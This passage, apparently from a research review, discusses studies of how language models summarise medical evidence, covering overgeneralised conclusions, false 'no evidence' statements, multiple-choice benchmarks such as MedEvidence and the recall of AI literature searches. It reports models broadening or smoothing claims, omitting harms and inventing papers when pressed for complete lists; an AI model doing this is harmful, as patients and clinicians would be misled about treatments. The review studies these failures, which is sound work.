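The example of a certainty illusion is the closest these ratings come to a false "no evidence" statement. The review compared medical treatment alone with medical treatment plus endovascular therapy, in which doctors treat a narrowed brain artery from inside the vessel. It found moderate-certainty evidence that adding the procedure raises the short-term risk of stroke and death, but the generated summary conveyed low confidence in the evidence. Excess caution, usually considered the safer mistake, weakens a warning here, and a patient might go ahead with a procedure that, according to the review, probably increases those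 risks.

Tang and colleagues report no separate rate for understated certainty in their main article. But they found no fabricated errors in ChatGPT's summaries, and a claim of insufficient evidence with no basis in the source should have counted as one. ChatGPT therefore probably did not add such claims often, at least when the source included the reviewers' own assessment. This does not rule out frequent vague calls for more research, because a specialist might have thought them too harmless to report.

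The same specialists judged that 28% of the human reviewers' conclusions contained fabricated information. Tang and colleagues warn that this figure may be too high, because the specialists compared the conclusions only with the abstracts. One detail they judged to be fabricated, the severity of the patients' artery disease, was in the full review.

Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, had ChatGPT-4o write plain-language summaries from the abstracts of 18 recent Cochrane reviews. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group assessed these and the published human versions without knowing which was which. They judged the limitations of the evidence to be sufficiently described in 23 of 36 ratings of the generated summaries (64%) and 13 of 36 ratings of the human ones (36%).

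The model did well, but the comparison favoured it. The researchers based both the prompt and the checklist on Cochrane's guidance for such summaries, which the human authors may not have followed. The two checkers were co-authors of the study, and the 36 ratings cover only 18 summaries, so the difference is less certain than the P value of 0.018 suggests.

Another weakness of the checklist item is that it gives a point for describing the limitations sufficiently, without a separate check that the doubt is justified. A stock sentence about low confidence in the evidence might earn the point whether the review's trials were weak or strong. However, raters judged the description insufficient in over a third of their ratings of ChatGPT's summaries, so leaving out doubt was still a common fault even with a carefully developed prompt.

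### Conclusions broader than the study

The largest set of ratings concerns how far a summary extends a study's conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it made a claim about a whole category of people or things without a word such as "some" or "75%", used the present tense where the past tense would describe only the people studied, or recommended an action.

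Peters and Chin-Yee tested newer models on 100 medical abstracts in March 2025. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion, so a summary could introduce one in only the other 80 and remove one in only those 20. Peters and Chin-Yee give their rates out of 100, but the percentages below are out of 80 or 20. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

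| Model | Broader than the abstract, simple prompt (of 80) | Broader, accuracy prompt (of 80) | Narrower than the abstract, simple prompt (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 73 (91%) | 2 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 61 (76%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 67 (84%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | not tested | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | not tested | 2 (10%) |
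| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 8 (10%) | 3 (15%) |

LLaMA and ChatGPT-4o clearly broadened claims more often than they narrowed them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5, the rates of broader and narrower claims are fairly close after adjusting for the fewer chances to narrow a claim. The last column isn't a count of false "no evidence" statements, because a summary counts as narrower even if it only changes a paper's present tense to the past.

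Asking for accuracy led most models to generalise more, and roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the whole study. DeepSeek's count of such conclusions rose from 29 to 67, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely words, than at 0.7. Developers should be a little careful about lowering the temperature, because favouring the most likely wording may have made stock phrases more common in the fine-tuned models.

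Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI-generated summaries of 100 full medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new research for doctors. The AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion compared with the human summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

The rates don't measure how often readers would be misled. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original wording as their standard and did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader claim. Some of the changes are slight. In one example, the abstract's statement that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer became "is associated" in the summary, a change that would lead few doctors to act differently.

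Other changes matter more, such as those in LLaMA's summary of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. In the trial, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without certain other treatments, but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA's summary was that "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in young people with the disease. This omits the dose, the comparison with placebo and the length of the trial, and a reader could assume that the drug is safe for years.

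The word "generic" has two meanings here. In linguistics, a generic is a claim about a whole category without a quantifier, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". A generic conclusion is one that would fit many different reviews. LLaMA's sentence on dulaglutide is generic only in the first sense, because it names a drug, a group of patients and an outcome. Without those details, it would say "the treatment is effective", which would fit any review with a favourable result. That conclusion is as generic as "further trials are needed", though only the latter could be mistaken for modesty.

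Broadening a finding can also produce a false statement of no effect. In one abstract, people "did not" have significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat when they drank caffeinated coffee than when they avoided caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense turns a non-significant difference in one study into a general statement about coffee. Readers of the summary can't tell whether the study could rule out a meaningful increase.

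Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may explain the tendency, though their study did not test this. Companies train general-purpose models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer confident, widely applicable answers. If so, the prompted models picked up confident wording from those ratings, much as the Cochrane-trained models picked up doubtful wording from the text they were trained on.

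A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), offers some indirect support for a link with wording. The researchers asked 432 people to rate 18 research conclusions worded as generics, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". They put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. Laypeople judged the generic versions more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. A model that rates generics this highly may also tend to write them, but survey ratings are weak evidence of how it summarises.

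Spin in abstracts, meaning wording that makes results look better than they are, can add to the problem. According to *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), spin in abstracts of cancer trials influences models more than it influences clinicians and medical researchers. The models could identify spin when asked to look for it, but still repeated it in plain-language summaries. A model might do the same with the abstract of the third felbamate trial, which describes a "strong" effect after a non-significant result.

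### Unsupported claims about single trials

A more recent study, *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), directly rated how well the source supported the summaries. It used 200 completed trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov (146 on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes). GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of each trial, one for doctors, one for patients and one for the organisations that pay for treatment, for a total of 1,800. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of filling the gap.

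Software scored all the summaries, but one person rated only 51 pairs of outputs by hand. The rating scale covered six dimensions, each scored from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims, which Williams defines as claims that go beyond the trial data, had the lowest mean, at 1.55. Factual accuracy, which covers numerical results, was next lowest at 2.29. Selective reporting averaged 2.71 and statistical integrity 2.73.

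A mean of 1.55 implies that at least 23 of the 51 ratings were a 1, if every rating was a whole number. This is a high rate of clear violations for a task in which the model receives one short record and is explicitly told to stay within it. The three models had broadly similar scores, and texts for patients tended to do slightly worse on this dimension, perhaps because plain language requires more rewording.

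By the same arithmetic, at least 36 of the 51 ratings for selective reporting were perfect. Williams takes the mean of 2.71 as a sign that the models tended to present results favourably, but they seem to have done so only occasionally. One person's ratings of 51 pairs are a small basis for judging 1,800 summaries, and without a second rater there is no measure of how consistent the ratings are.

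Williams did not count "no evidence" statements separately. His example of an unsupported claim is a sentence about how a drug works that has no basis in the trial record. Unsupported "no evidence" statements would belong in the same dimension, so the score of 1.55 could partly reflect them, but the published ratings don't show how much.

The instruction to acknowledge missing data also makes such statements harder to judge. The models received seven fields from each record, including the main outcomes and results but no separate field for side effects. Suppose a summary for an insurer contains the sentence "No safety data are available." That may be a fair description of the seven fields, but the insurer will take it as a statement about the trial, and the full registry entry or published report may list the side effects in detail. A rater who has only the model's input would accept the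 sentence, while one who has read a full report that lists side effects would mark it as false.

### Side effects left out

Omissions can mislead readers about certainty even when every sentence is true. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe the evidence for six drug regimens used in multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) and a related disease. The prompts named the regimen and the disease and asked for citations, but supplied no studies. The ratings therefore measure accuracy and can't show whether a model was faithful to a given set of trials.

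Two blood-disease specialists rated the texts without knowing which model had written them. Scores in the first two rows of the table are out of 5. Scores in the third row are out of 4, where 4 means no hallucinations.

| Rating | Claude 3.5 | ChatGPT 4.0 | Gemini 1.0 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.92 | 3.25 | 3.17 | 1.92 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 1.67 |
| Hallucinations | 4.00 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 1.92 |
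| Needed only minimal editing | 67% | 33% | 17% | 8% |

Claude got a perfect score for avoiding hallucinations, but the specialists noted that its texts often minimised or left out evidence of toxicity. A doctor who read about a regimen's benefits but little about its harms might conclude that it has few. The effect is similar to that of a false statement that there is no evidence of harm, but a check for invented facts would not detect the omission.

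Llama made a more direct error about harm when it described one drug combination in the ENDURANCE trial as having "similar efficacy but improved tolerability" compared with another. Rubinstein and colleagues call this misleading because the trial did not show that the combination was more effective or better tolerated.

The specialists also remarked on generic statements and flowery language. Raters had a similar impression in *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, published in 2026, which compared generated answers with those in published evidence reports. The mean score for how well the two matched was 2.86 out of 5. The generated answers contained more general background and were less relevant to the question than the published ones. Such background can take the place of a finding the reader expects, though it is not a false conclusion.

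### No recent count of false doubt

We found no expert ratings from 2025 or 2026 that count false "no evidence" statements or stock calls for more research in summaries by prompted models. The closest studies use broader categories, which could include these errors without identifying them separately.

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a short summary on a question about headaches, and three models wrote summaries on the same questions from PubMed abstracts. The specialists then rated one another's summaries and the models' without knowing who or what had written each one, taking off a point for each flaw. For correctness, the human summaries averaged 9.14 out of 10, Claude Sonnet's 9.12, Llama 3.1's 8.56 and GPT-4o's 8.16.

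On this form, a false claim of insufficient evidence would probably lose a point for misinterpreting the literature, and a stock call for trials might lose one for unnecessary information. The total scores would not show either problem separately because they also cover many other faults. The specialists' written comments are more informative. They welcomed a remark that it was "too premature to draw any definitive conclusion" on a disputed topic, so they did not regard doubt as a fault in itself. They also identified some texts as AI-generated because these included a false statement that they were systematic reviews, an error similar to the stock openings of the MS^2 models.

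Some newer measures assess only overstatement. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, used software to compare the main claims in long generated reports with the documents they cited. "Smoothing" means stating a conclusion more firmly or more broadly than those documents allow. The share of claims with material smoothing was 23–32% for two versions of GPT-5.6, depending on the set of questions. It was 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research.

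These reports were not specifically medical, and no expert checked each score. But they come from far more recent systems than the ones Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and they show the same tendency to claim too much. As defined, the measure would not flag a report that wrongly called good evidence inconclusive, so a model could improve its score by hedging everything.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested both directions, though on research questions in general rather than on treatments. He gave models 40 questions that earlier research had not answered, taken from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6-Astra correctly classed 98% of them as unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In the other answers, it left out a "no evidence" statement that would have been true and tended to make the question sound partly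 studied.

When Zyskind supplied papers that did answer a question, the models recognised this in 88–100% of ordinary answers. The remaining answers, at most 12%, may not all have claimed that research was missing. This is the most direct recent evidence that current models seldom deny evidence they are given. It doesn't cover the harder medical case, in which several trials exist and the model has to decide whether they are good enough to settle the question. Tests with fixed answer options, such as the one by Polzak and colleagues, can count errors in that decision, but not the stock sentences a model adds when it writes freely.

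## Tests with a known correct conclusion

Judging whether the doubt in a free-text summary is justified is hard because the rater first has to work out what a fair verdict on the studies would be. Questions with fixed answers avoid most of that work. Researchers turn one finding from a published review into a question with a short list of possible answers, then give a model the studies behind the finding. The reviewers' conclusion counts as the correct answer. The model can err through false doubt, answering "uncertain" when the reviewers reached a conclusion, or through false certainty, reaching a conclusion when they did not.

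### Five possible answers

The most thoroughly documented test of this kind is MedEvidence, by Polzak and colleagues. Three annotators wrote 284 questions from the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. For example, one compares the cholera vaccine Dukoral with placebo, and the correct answer is that the risk of cholera after two years is lower. The model receives the abstracts of the relevant trials, or the full papers where their licence allows it. It explains its reasoning and then picks one of five answers:

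| Answer | When the annotators treated it as correct |
|---|---|
| Higher | The reviewers reported an increase, either firmly or with a word such as "may" |
| Lower | The reviewers reported a decrease, either firmly or with a word such as "may" |
| No difference | The reviewers wrote "no difference" or "no significant difference" |
| Uncertain effect | The reviewers analysed the data but were too unsure to draw a conclusion |
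| Insufficient data | The reviewers found no data on the question, or too little to analyse |

"Uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" are no-evidence statements, while "no difference" is a no-effect statement. Mo and colleagues reused the questions but left out the 81 with a no-evidence answer. A model that always answered "no difference" would be right on about 94 (46%) of the remaining 203 questions, and on about a third of the full 284.

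The answer key counts "no significant difference" as "no difference", the confusion that Altman and Bland warned about. One question asks whether closing a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. Two trials found no significant difference. The third just missed significance in its main analysis (P = 0.08) but reached it in two other analyses. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", and Polzak and colleagues marked it wrong because the reviewers had reported no difference. They rightly point out that reviewers normally rely on the main analysis, but a P value of 0.08 doesn't show that the treatments are equal, so some of the false doubt in this test is defensible.

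The annotators also discarded findings where the reviewers saw a difference but were very uncertain about it. These resemble the reviews that the doctors in Wallace and colleagues' study disagreed about, so the test leaves out some of the hardest cases.

*TRIALPANORAMA* (2025) includes a larger test that covers 1,000 reviews. Its possible answers include "limited evidence" and "effective with adverse effects". The first describes the strength of the evidence and the second describes an effect, so a wrong choice between them is harder to interpret.

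### Counting significant results

Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models. DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate, at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Three clinicians each answered 20 questions from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 72%. With so few questions, chance could explain the gap between the clinicians and the best model. The clinicians still disagreed with the reviewers more than a quarter of the time, so some answers in the key are evidently hard to derive from the material supplied, and a model's answer can be marked wrong even when it is a reasonable reading of the input.

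Recall is the share of questions with a given correct answer that a model gets right. On average, it was highest for "higher" and "lower", somewhat lower for "no difference" and "insufficient data", and lowest for "uncertain effect", on which every model did poorly. Models with an overall accuracy of at least 40% seldom chose "uncertain effect" and confused it with "no difference". When "uncertain effect" was the correct answer, they therefore typically expressed false certainty, often by stating that there was no effect.

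GPT-4.1 made this mistake on a question about two ways of managing fluids around an operation. In one trial, 15% of patients whose fluids were restricted had major complications, compared with 5% of patients whose fluids were adjusted according to measurements of their circulation. In another, the figures were 8% and 2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4.1's answer was "no difference". The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the studies had limitations, the results were imprecise and some of the evidence was indirect. A trial too small to confirm a threefold difference in complications is also too small to show that the treatments are equally safe.

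DeepSeek R1 made the opposite error on a question about cholinesterase inhibitors for cognitive problems in multiple sclerosis. In one trial, clinicians reported significantly more improvement with the drug donepezil than with placebo (P = 0.036). A larger trial found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant (P = 0.097). DeepSeek R1 treated these results as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the trials and found a significant improvement. Eleven of the 24 models in this analysis got the question wrong.

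In a third case, a trial of the drug doxepin reported a significant reduction in fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease, and DeepSeek R1 answered "lower". The reviewers had judged the data insufficient because there were only 12 patients.

A reader could get all three of these answers by counting significant results, concluding that the treatment works if all are significant, that it makes no difference if none are, and that the answer is unknown if they are mixed. Polzak and colleagues often note in their comments on individual answers that the model did not try to pool the trials. They chose the cases by hand, so the cases can't show how often models count results instead of pooling them. But if this is common, it produces both false doubt and false certainty, and making a model more cautious in general would reduce false certainty while increasing false doubt. False doubt would be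 most likely when some trials reach significance and others narrowly miss it, which is when pooling helps most.

One question concerned a trial of 87 premature babies that compared two ways of monitoring feeding. There were two cases of a serious bowel disease in one group and none in the other. DeepSeek V3 was the only one of 24 models to correctly answer "uncertain effect", noting that the trial was too small and had too few cases to settle the matter.

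### Both error rates for GPT-5

Recall for "uncertain" answers measures only false certainty. To measure false doubt, one also needs to know how often the model wrongly answered "uncertain". *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) gives enough figures to calculate both rates for GPT-5. The study used GPT-4o to turn the abstracts of about 8,500 Cochrane reviews into questions whose correct answer was "yes", "no" or "no evidence". GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly.

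The correct answer was "no evidence" for 1,054 questions. GPT-5 got about 390 of these right (recall 0.37) and gave a definite answer to the other 660 or so. Only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were correct (precision 0.30), so it must have given that answer about 390 / 0.30 = 1,300 times, and about 910 of those answers were wrong.

| GPT-5's answer | Correct answer was "yes" or "no" | Correct answer was "no evidence" |
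|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | about 6,570 | about 660 |
| "No evidence" | about 910 | about 390 |
| Total | 7,476 | 1,054 |

The rate of false certainty was 63% (660 of 1,054), and the rate of false doubt was 12% (910 of 7,476). False doubt was still the more frequent error because questions with a definite answer outnumbered the others by seven to one. Most of a model's expressions of uncertainty can therefore be wrong even if it usually gives a definite answer when the evidence is uncertain.

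These rates do not apply directly to summaries, since GPT-5 saw only the question and answered from memory. In that situation, "no evidence" may often mean that the model has learned little about the topic. Its accuracy was 59% for reviews with the fewest citations and 79% for those with the most, which fits this explanation.

The labels are also imperfect. Wang and Chen checked 100 of them and found 86 fully consistent with the review and 6 partly correct. If even 5% of the 7,476 questions labelled "yes" or "no" should have been labelled "no evidence", about 370 labels would be wrong, and some of the 910 apparent cases of false doubt would be correct answers. GPT-4o assigned "no evidence" to only 12% of the reviews, whereas Clarke and colleagues found a verdict of insufficient evidence in 58%. This is partly because Clarke and colleagues counted a review if the verdict applied to any of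 its interventions, but GPT-4o may also have labelled some inconclusive reviews "no".

### Asking models to be more cautious

Mo and colleagues gave nine models a sceptical prompt, which increased the share of "uncertain" answers but reduced the share that matched the reviewers' conclusions. All 203 questions have a definite answer, so every additional "uncertain" about a real treatment counts as false doubt. Another prompt, which told the model to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer, made no difference.

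The extra caution would be justified if the models applied it mainly to evidence that warranted it. In Mo and colleagues' altered trials, however, their caution depended only weakly on whether the treatment made sense. Even with the sceptical prompt, replacing the real treatments with substitutes raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

Some of the models' explanations show how they got past the problem. One model suggested that a "SIM card" in a trial might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another simply planned to subtract the standard group's result from the "ladder" group's. The researchers also measured the probability that models gave to each answer before writing any reasoning. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, supplying the trials concentrated the probability on one answer and left almost none on "uncertain".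 A request to reason sceptically therefore has to overcome a strong initial preference.

Without questions on which the reviewers were unsure, the test measures the harm the sceptical prompt does for real treatments but not its main benefit. In an invented example, a model answers 280 questions. The reviewers reached a conclusion on 200, of which the model gets 140 right, and were unsure about the other 80, of which it gets 20 right. A cautious prompt then makes it switch to "uncertain" on 20 of the 200, including 14 it had answered correctly, and on 16 of the 80, where "uncertain" is the right answer. Correct answers rise only from 160 to 162, but there are 20 more cases of false doubt and 16 fewer of false certainty. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error does more harm.

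Polzak and colleagues tried several other changes to the prompt. The most elaborate told the model to act as a Cochrane reviewer, summarise each study, grade its evidence, and then answer from its summaries. This improved the five weakest models but made several of the strongest worse, with a drop of nearly 20% for DeepSeek V3. The models answered without the original studies, so the drops may be due to information lost in the summaries rather than to grading the evidence. GPT-3's two-step summaries of Cochrane reviews may have lost information in the same way.

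Adding three worked examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 45% to 63% but lowered DeepSeek V3's from 62% to about 58%. Without examples, Llama 4 Maverick gave valid answers to fewer than 60% of the questions, so the examples may mainly have taught it the required format. Omitting the step-by-step reasoning changed accuracy by at most two percentage points in the five models tested. For all these variations, the researchers compared accuracy rather than the share of "uncertain" answers. As the invented example shows, a model's caution could have changed considerably with little effect on accuracy.

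### Missing and false sources

A model might also choose the right answer from memory. When Polzak and colleagues withheld the studies, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 62% to 32%, and GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 56% to 43%. Most of DeepSeek V3's accuracy above chance therefore depended on the studies.

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, made a similar comparison with written conclusions. They chose 81 meta-analyses published between 2018 and 2025 and asked models to write the conclusion of each from its title, either alone or with the abstracts of all the original studies. Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B) scored the results from 0 to 5 for how well they matched the published conclusions. o4-mini was also one of the models tested, so it helped score its own conclusions. On a sample of 20 meta-analyses, these scores correlated strongly (up to 0.81) with those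 of nine people with biomedical training, none of whom were doctors.

The first column of scores below is for models that had only the title but could break the question into parts and revise a draft. The last column is for tests in which the researchers had reversed the factual claims in all the abstracts.

| Model | Title only | Correct abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
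| o4-mini | 2.70 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.27 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.17 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.98 |

The abstracts made surprisingly little difference to the scores of the two strongest models, though the models may still have used them. When scored on overall agreement, a model earns credit for naming the right treatment and outcome and adding a plausible verdict, which it can often do from the title. A question with fixed answers gives no partial credit, so it better shows whether a model needs the evidence.

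The choice of meta-analyses may also have affected the results. Ha and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate whether each published conclusion could reasonably follow from the abstracts, and kept only the meta-analyses with high ratings. This made the task fairer, but it probably removed many conclusions of "insufficient evidence" that were based on flaws described only in the full papers. It may also have favoured Gemini, which later got the highest score.

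The researchers describe the low scores with reversed abstracts as a failure to reject false evidence. However, the models' false conclusions may have been well supported by the abstracts they received. If every abstract reports that a drug failed, a faithful summary will report the same and get a low score because it disagrees with the published conclusion. A careful human reader might do no better, unless the reversed claims contradicted the figures in the abstracts or well-known facts.

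The result is evidence against the idea that models make no-evidence statements whenever the evidence contradicts what they learned in training. Here the evidence was the reverse of the published findings, and according to Ha and colleagues, the models wrote coherent false conclusions from it. The scores alone would not show this, because a summary that wrongly reported insufficient evidence would probably have scored badly too.

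### Preference training as a possible cause

Preference training, in which developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, could plausibly make the chatbot more or less cautious. People may prefer careful answers about health, which would encourage hedging, or clear ones, which would discourage it.

The limited evidence points towards confidence. Polzak and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Leng and colleagues for the finding that preference training makes models more overconfident. This agrees with Peters and Chin-Yee's suggestion about why chatbots write overly broad conclusions. But the finding concerns overconfidence in general and doesn't show why a model gives a particular verdict on a set of trials.

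Safety training, which teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, is another possible source of hedging, but Mo and colleagues found little sign that it had this effect. When they used GPT-5-mini to create the altered trials, it refused three times to write one in which the treatment was a toxic substance. But in the tests, GPT-5-mini and the other models answered every question, including those about poisons.

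None of these tests compared the same model before and after preference or safety training, so the idea that either kind of training causes unsupported "no evidence" statements is conjecture. A developer with both versions of a model could give them the 284 MedEvidence questions and see whether the share of answers expressing false doubt changed.

Polzak and colleagues compared several medical models with the general-purpose models they were built from. The additional medical training never improved accuracy and usually reduced it. Some of the medical models were bad at following the required format, so their low scores partly reflect invalid answers.

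### From a chosen answer to a written summary

Multiple-choice questions show which verdict a model gives when it has to choose one, but they may overstate how often it would express uncertainty unprompted, because "uncertain" is one of the listed options. Mo and colleagues also collected free-form answers to their questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort them into the same categories, which it did correctly in 65 of 70 cases checked by hand. When the models had no trials to read, they expressed uncertainty less often in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones.

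They also miss changes in the strength of a claim. "Reduces" and "may reduce" both count as "lower" in MedEvidence, so a model can drop the "may" without losing a mark. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) addresses this by scoring written answers separately on the direction of the effect and on whether the wording fits the GRADE certainty. It has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight models searched the literature themselves and could find and read the review each question came from. The most common fault was wording that did not match the certainty, which occurred in 19% to 33% of answers, depending on the model. In 78% of those answers, the wording was too strong.

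If the wording was too weak in all the rest, roughly 4% to 7% of the answers were too cautious. That share would include mild cases, such as "probably reduces" for a high-certainty result, as well as false claims of no evidence. The figures are provisional because a language model scored the answers and physicians had not finished reviewing the criteria Gumus had drafted.

Multiple-choice scores also ignore stock sentences, such as calls for further research. One MedEvidence question is whether a nerve-sparing operation for cervical cancer affects disease-free survival. The reviewers found no difference, based on a single trial. Llama 3.0 8B answered "higher", citing three studies although it had received only one, and later added that further research was needed to confirm the findings. The scoring would record only the wrong answer, so the model would have received full marks if it had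 chosen "no difference" and added the same sentence.

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. The newest commercial models were GPT-5 in Wang and Chen's test, which supplied no studies, and GPT-5-mini in Mo and colleagues' test. Gumus tested no commercial models. The MedEvidence questions are public, so it would be easy to test newer models on them, although the answers may be in those models' training data.

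## When the model must find the studies itself

Each question in the MedEvidence test came with the relevant trials. A patient who asks a chatbot about a treatment supplies no trials, so the chatbot has to search for them or answer from memory. If its search misses them, it can report that no evidence exists, even if it would have summarised the trials correctly.

### From "we found nothing" to "there is nothing"

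Suppose six trials have tested whether a mouthguard helps teenagers who grind their teeth, and a parent asks an AI tool whether it does. Dentists call the device an occlusal splint and the habit bruxism. The tool searches with the parent's words, and only two of the trials appear among its top results. One included people aged 12 to 25, and the tool drops it because the abstract has no separate results for teenagers. The other measured pain, but its abstract mentions only tooth wear, so the tool drops it too. The model that writes the answer receives an empty list and produces "There is no evidence that mouthguards help teenagers who grind their teeth."

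An accurate answer would have been "This search found no suitable trials", and the parent could then have tried other search terms. An empty list of results supports that statement but not the claim about evidence in general. If one small trial had remained on the list, "the evidence is limited to one small trial" would have described the model's input accurately but misdescribed the research. Checking the summary against its sources can't catch this kind of error, because the missing trials are not among them.

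Human reviewers also infer that no evidence exists when they find none. A Cochrane review of stem cells for brain haemorrhage and related brain damage in preterm babies found no eligible studies and concluded that no evidence was currently available. That was reasonable because the reviewers had searched extensively up to a stated date, April 2022, and listed three trials still under way. Whether this inference is justified depends on how likely the search was to find a trial if one existed.

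If there are $n$ eligible studies and a search has an independent chance $r$ of finding each, it finds none with probability

$$(1-r)^n$$

With $r = 0.4$, the chance of missing every trial is 60% if there is one, 36% if there are two, 8% if there are five and less than 1% if there are ten. A false claim that no studies exist is therefore most likely when there are few trials, as with rare diseases or treatments for children. On well-studied questions, the model is more likely to find only a few of the trials and wrongly call the evidence limited. Real searches are worse than the formula suggests, because one badly chosen search term can miss all the trials.

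The share of "no studies" reports that are false also depends on how often there are no studies to find, as in about 10% of the Cochrane reviews that Banić and colleagues examined. Suppose a tool receives 100 questions and correctly reports "no studies" for the 10 that have none. If its search also misses every relevant study for 10 of the other 90, half of its 20 "no studies" reports will be false.

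### How much the searches miss

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Clark and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies that compared generative AI with human reviewers. Only three tested searching. The AI searches missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies, with a median of 91%. In one of the three, ChatGPT found one of 24 trials and Bing AI found two. Many of the 19 studies had weaknesses that probably made the AI look better than it was, such as researchers adjusting their prompts during the evaluation to get better results.

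Clark and colleagues last searched in January 2025, so their figures describe early chatbots. A later test shows how quickly such figures can go out of date. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues asked chatbots to find the 18 studies in their review of a radioactive drug for advanced prostate cancer. They ran the test in February 2025 and again in April, by which time several companies had updated their models.

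| Chatbot | Correct studies, February | Invented papers, February | Correct studies, April | Invented papers, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 | 30 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok | not tested | not tested | 8 | 1 |
| Le Chat | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Gemini went from the worst result to the best in two months, but it still missed five of the 18 studies. ChatGPT's first lists in February were short but contained no invented papers. It started inventing them when the researchers kept asking for more, so pressing a chatbot for a complete list could lead it to fill gaps with invented papers. Claude replied both times that it could not do the task because it had no access to PubMed, the main database of medical research. That answer is useful because readers can't mistake it for a finding about the drug.

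The test covered one topic, and the human review was already online. Grok found that review in a later task and presented its table of results, so some of the correct studies in the search task may also have come from the review's list.

### Lost in the search or lost in the selection

Elicit, a research assistant designed for literature reviews, picks the 500 records that seem most relevant to a question, then scores each one against a set of criteria. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested it on four published syntheses in February and March 2025. The last two in the table are Cochrane reviews. For each study Elicit missed, they recorded whether it was absent from the 500 records or was among them but rejected.

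| Topic | Studies in the original | Not among the 500 | Found but rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 56 | 31 | 11 | 14 |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 50 | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| Drugs to widen blood vessels during fertility treatment | 48 | 12 | 4 | 32 |
| Breast reconstruction after mastectomy | 41 | 21 | 8 | 12 |

Elicit missed 125 of the 195 studies. Its search didn't return 91 of them, and it dropped the other 34 during selection. The database it searches contained 76 of the 91, so the main problem was how it ranked records, not which records it could access.

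The reasons for rejection resemble those in the mouthguard example. Elicit rejected one fertility trial because it "doesn't explicitly report" outcomes such as live births, and others because of uncertainty about the study design or even the year of publication. Human reviewers normally read the full paper when the abstract doesn't answer such a question. Elicit also scored two copies of the same paper differently and kept only one.

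However, Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the human searches had missed. Lau and Golder put the average sensitivity of the human searches at 94.5%, which is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out any study that both the humans and Elicit missed.

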